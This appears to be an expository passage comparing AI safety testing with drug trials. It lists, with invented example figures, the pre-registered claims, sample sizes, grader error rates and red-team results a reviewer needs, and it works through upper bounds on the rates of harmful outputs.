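Kaur compares AI safety testing with drug trials. After disasters such as thalidomide, medicine came to require trials large enough for their purpose, with plans registered in advance. A developer can similarly state the claim, the tolerable rate of harmful outputs and the size of the test before seeing any results. The table lists what else a reviewer needs, with an invented example of each.

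| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and tolerable rates, fixed in advance | Mildly offensive answers below 2%; dangerous advice below 0.001% |
| Failures and sample size, before and after | 1,000 of 20,000 before; 180 of 20,000 after |
| Results by severity | Dangerous advice: 4 before, 3 after |
| Source of the prompts, and what they leave out | Random recent English conversations; no use of tools |
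| Sampling | One answer per prompt at temperature 1.0; 500 of the prompts repeated 1,000 times |
| Grader and its errors | A language model; people checked every flag; it missed 6 of 200 known failures |
| Differences between the two models | Same base model; only the safety ratings are new |
| Attacks on the system | Ten experts for 40 hours each, free to adapt their prompts |
| Performance of other safeguards on the same failures | The filter missed 20 of the 180 |
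| Conditions for reopening the case | Any change to the model, the filter or the available tools |

A reviewer could accept this reduction as strong evidence about mildly offensive answers in English conversations without tools. The upper bound on the rate of such answers is about 1%, half the tolerable rate, even after allowing for failures the grader missed. For dangerous advice, three failures in 20,000 give an upper bound of 0.039%, which is 39 times the limit the developer set. The observed rate of 0.015% is also 15 times too high, so the developer would need to change the model or add a safeguard shown to catch those failures before claiming to meet the limit.
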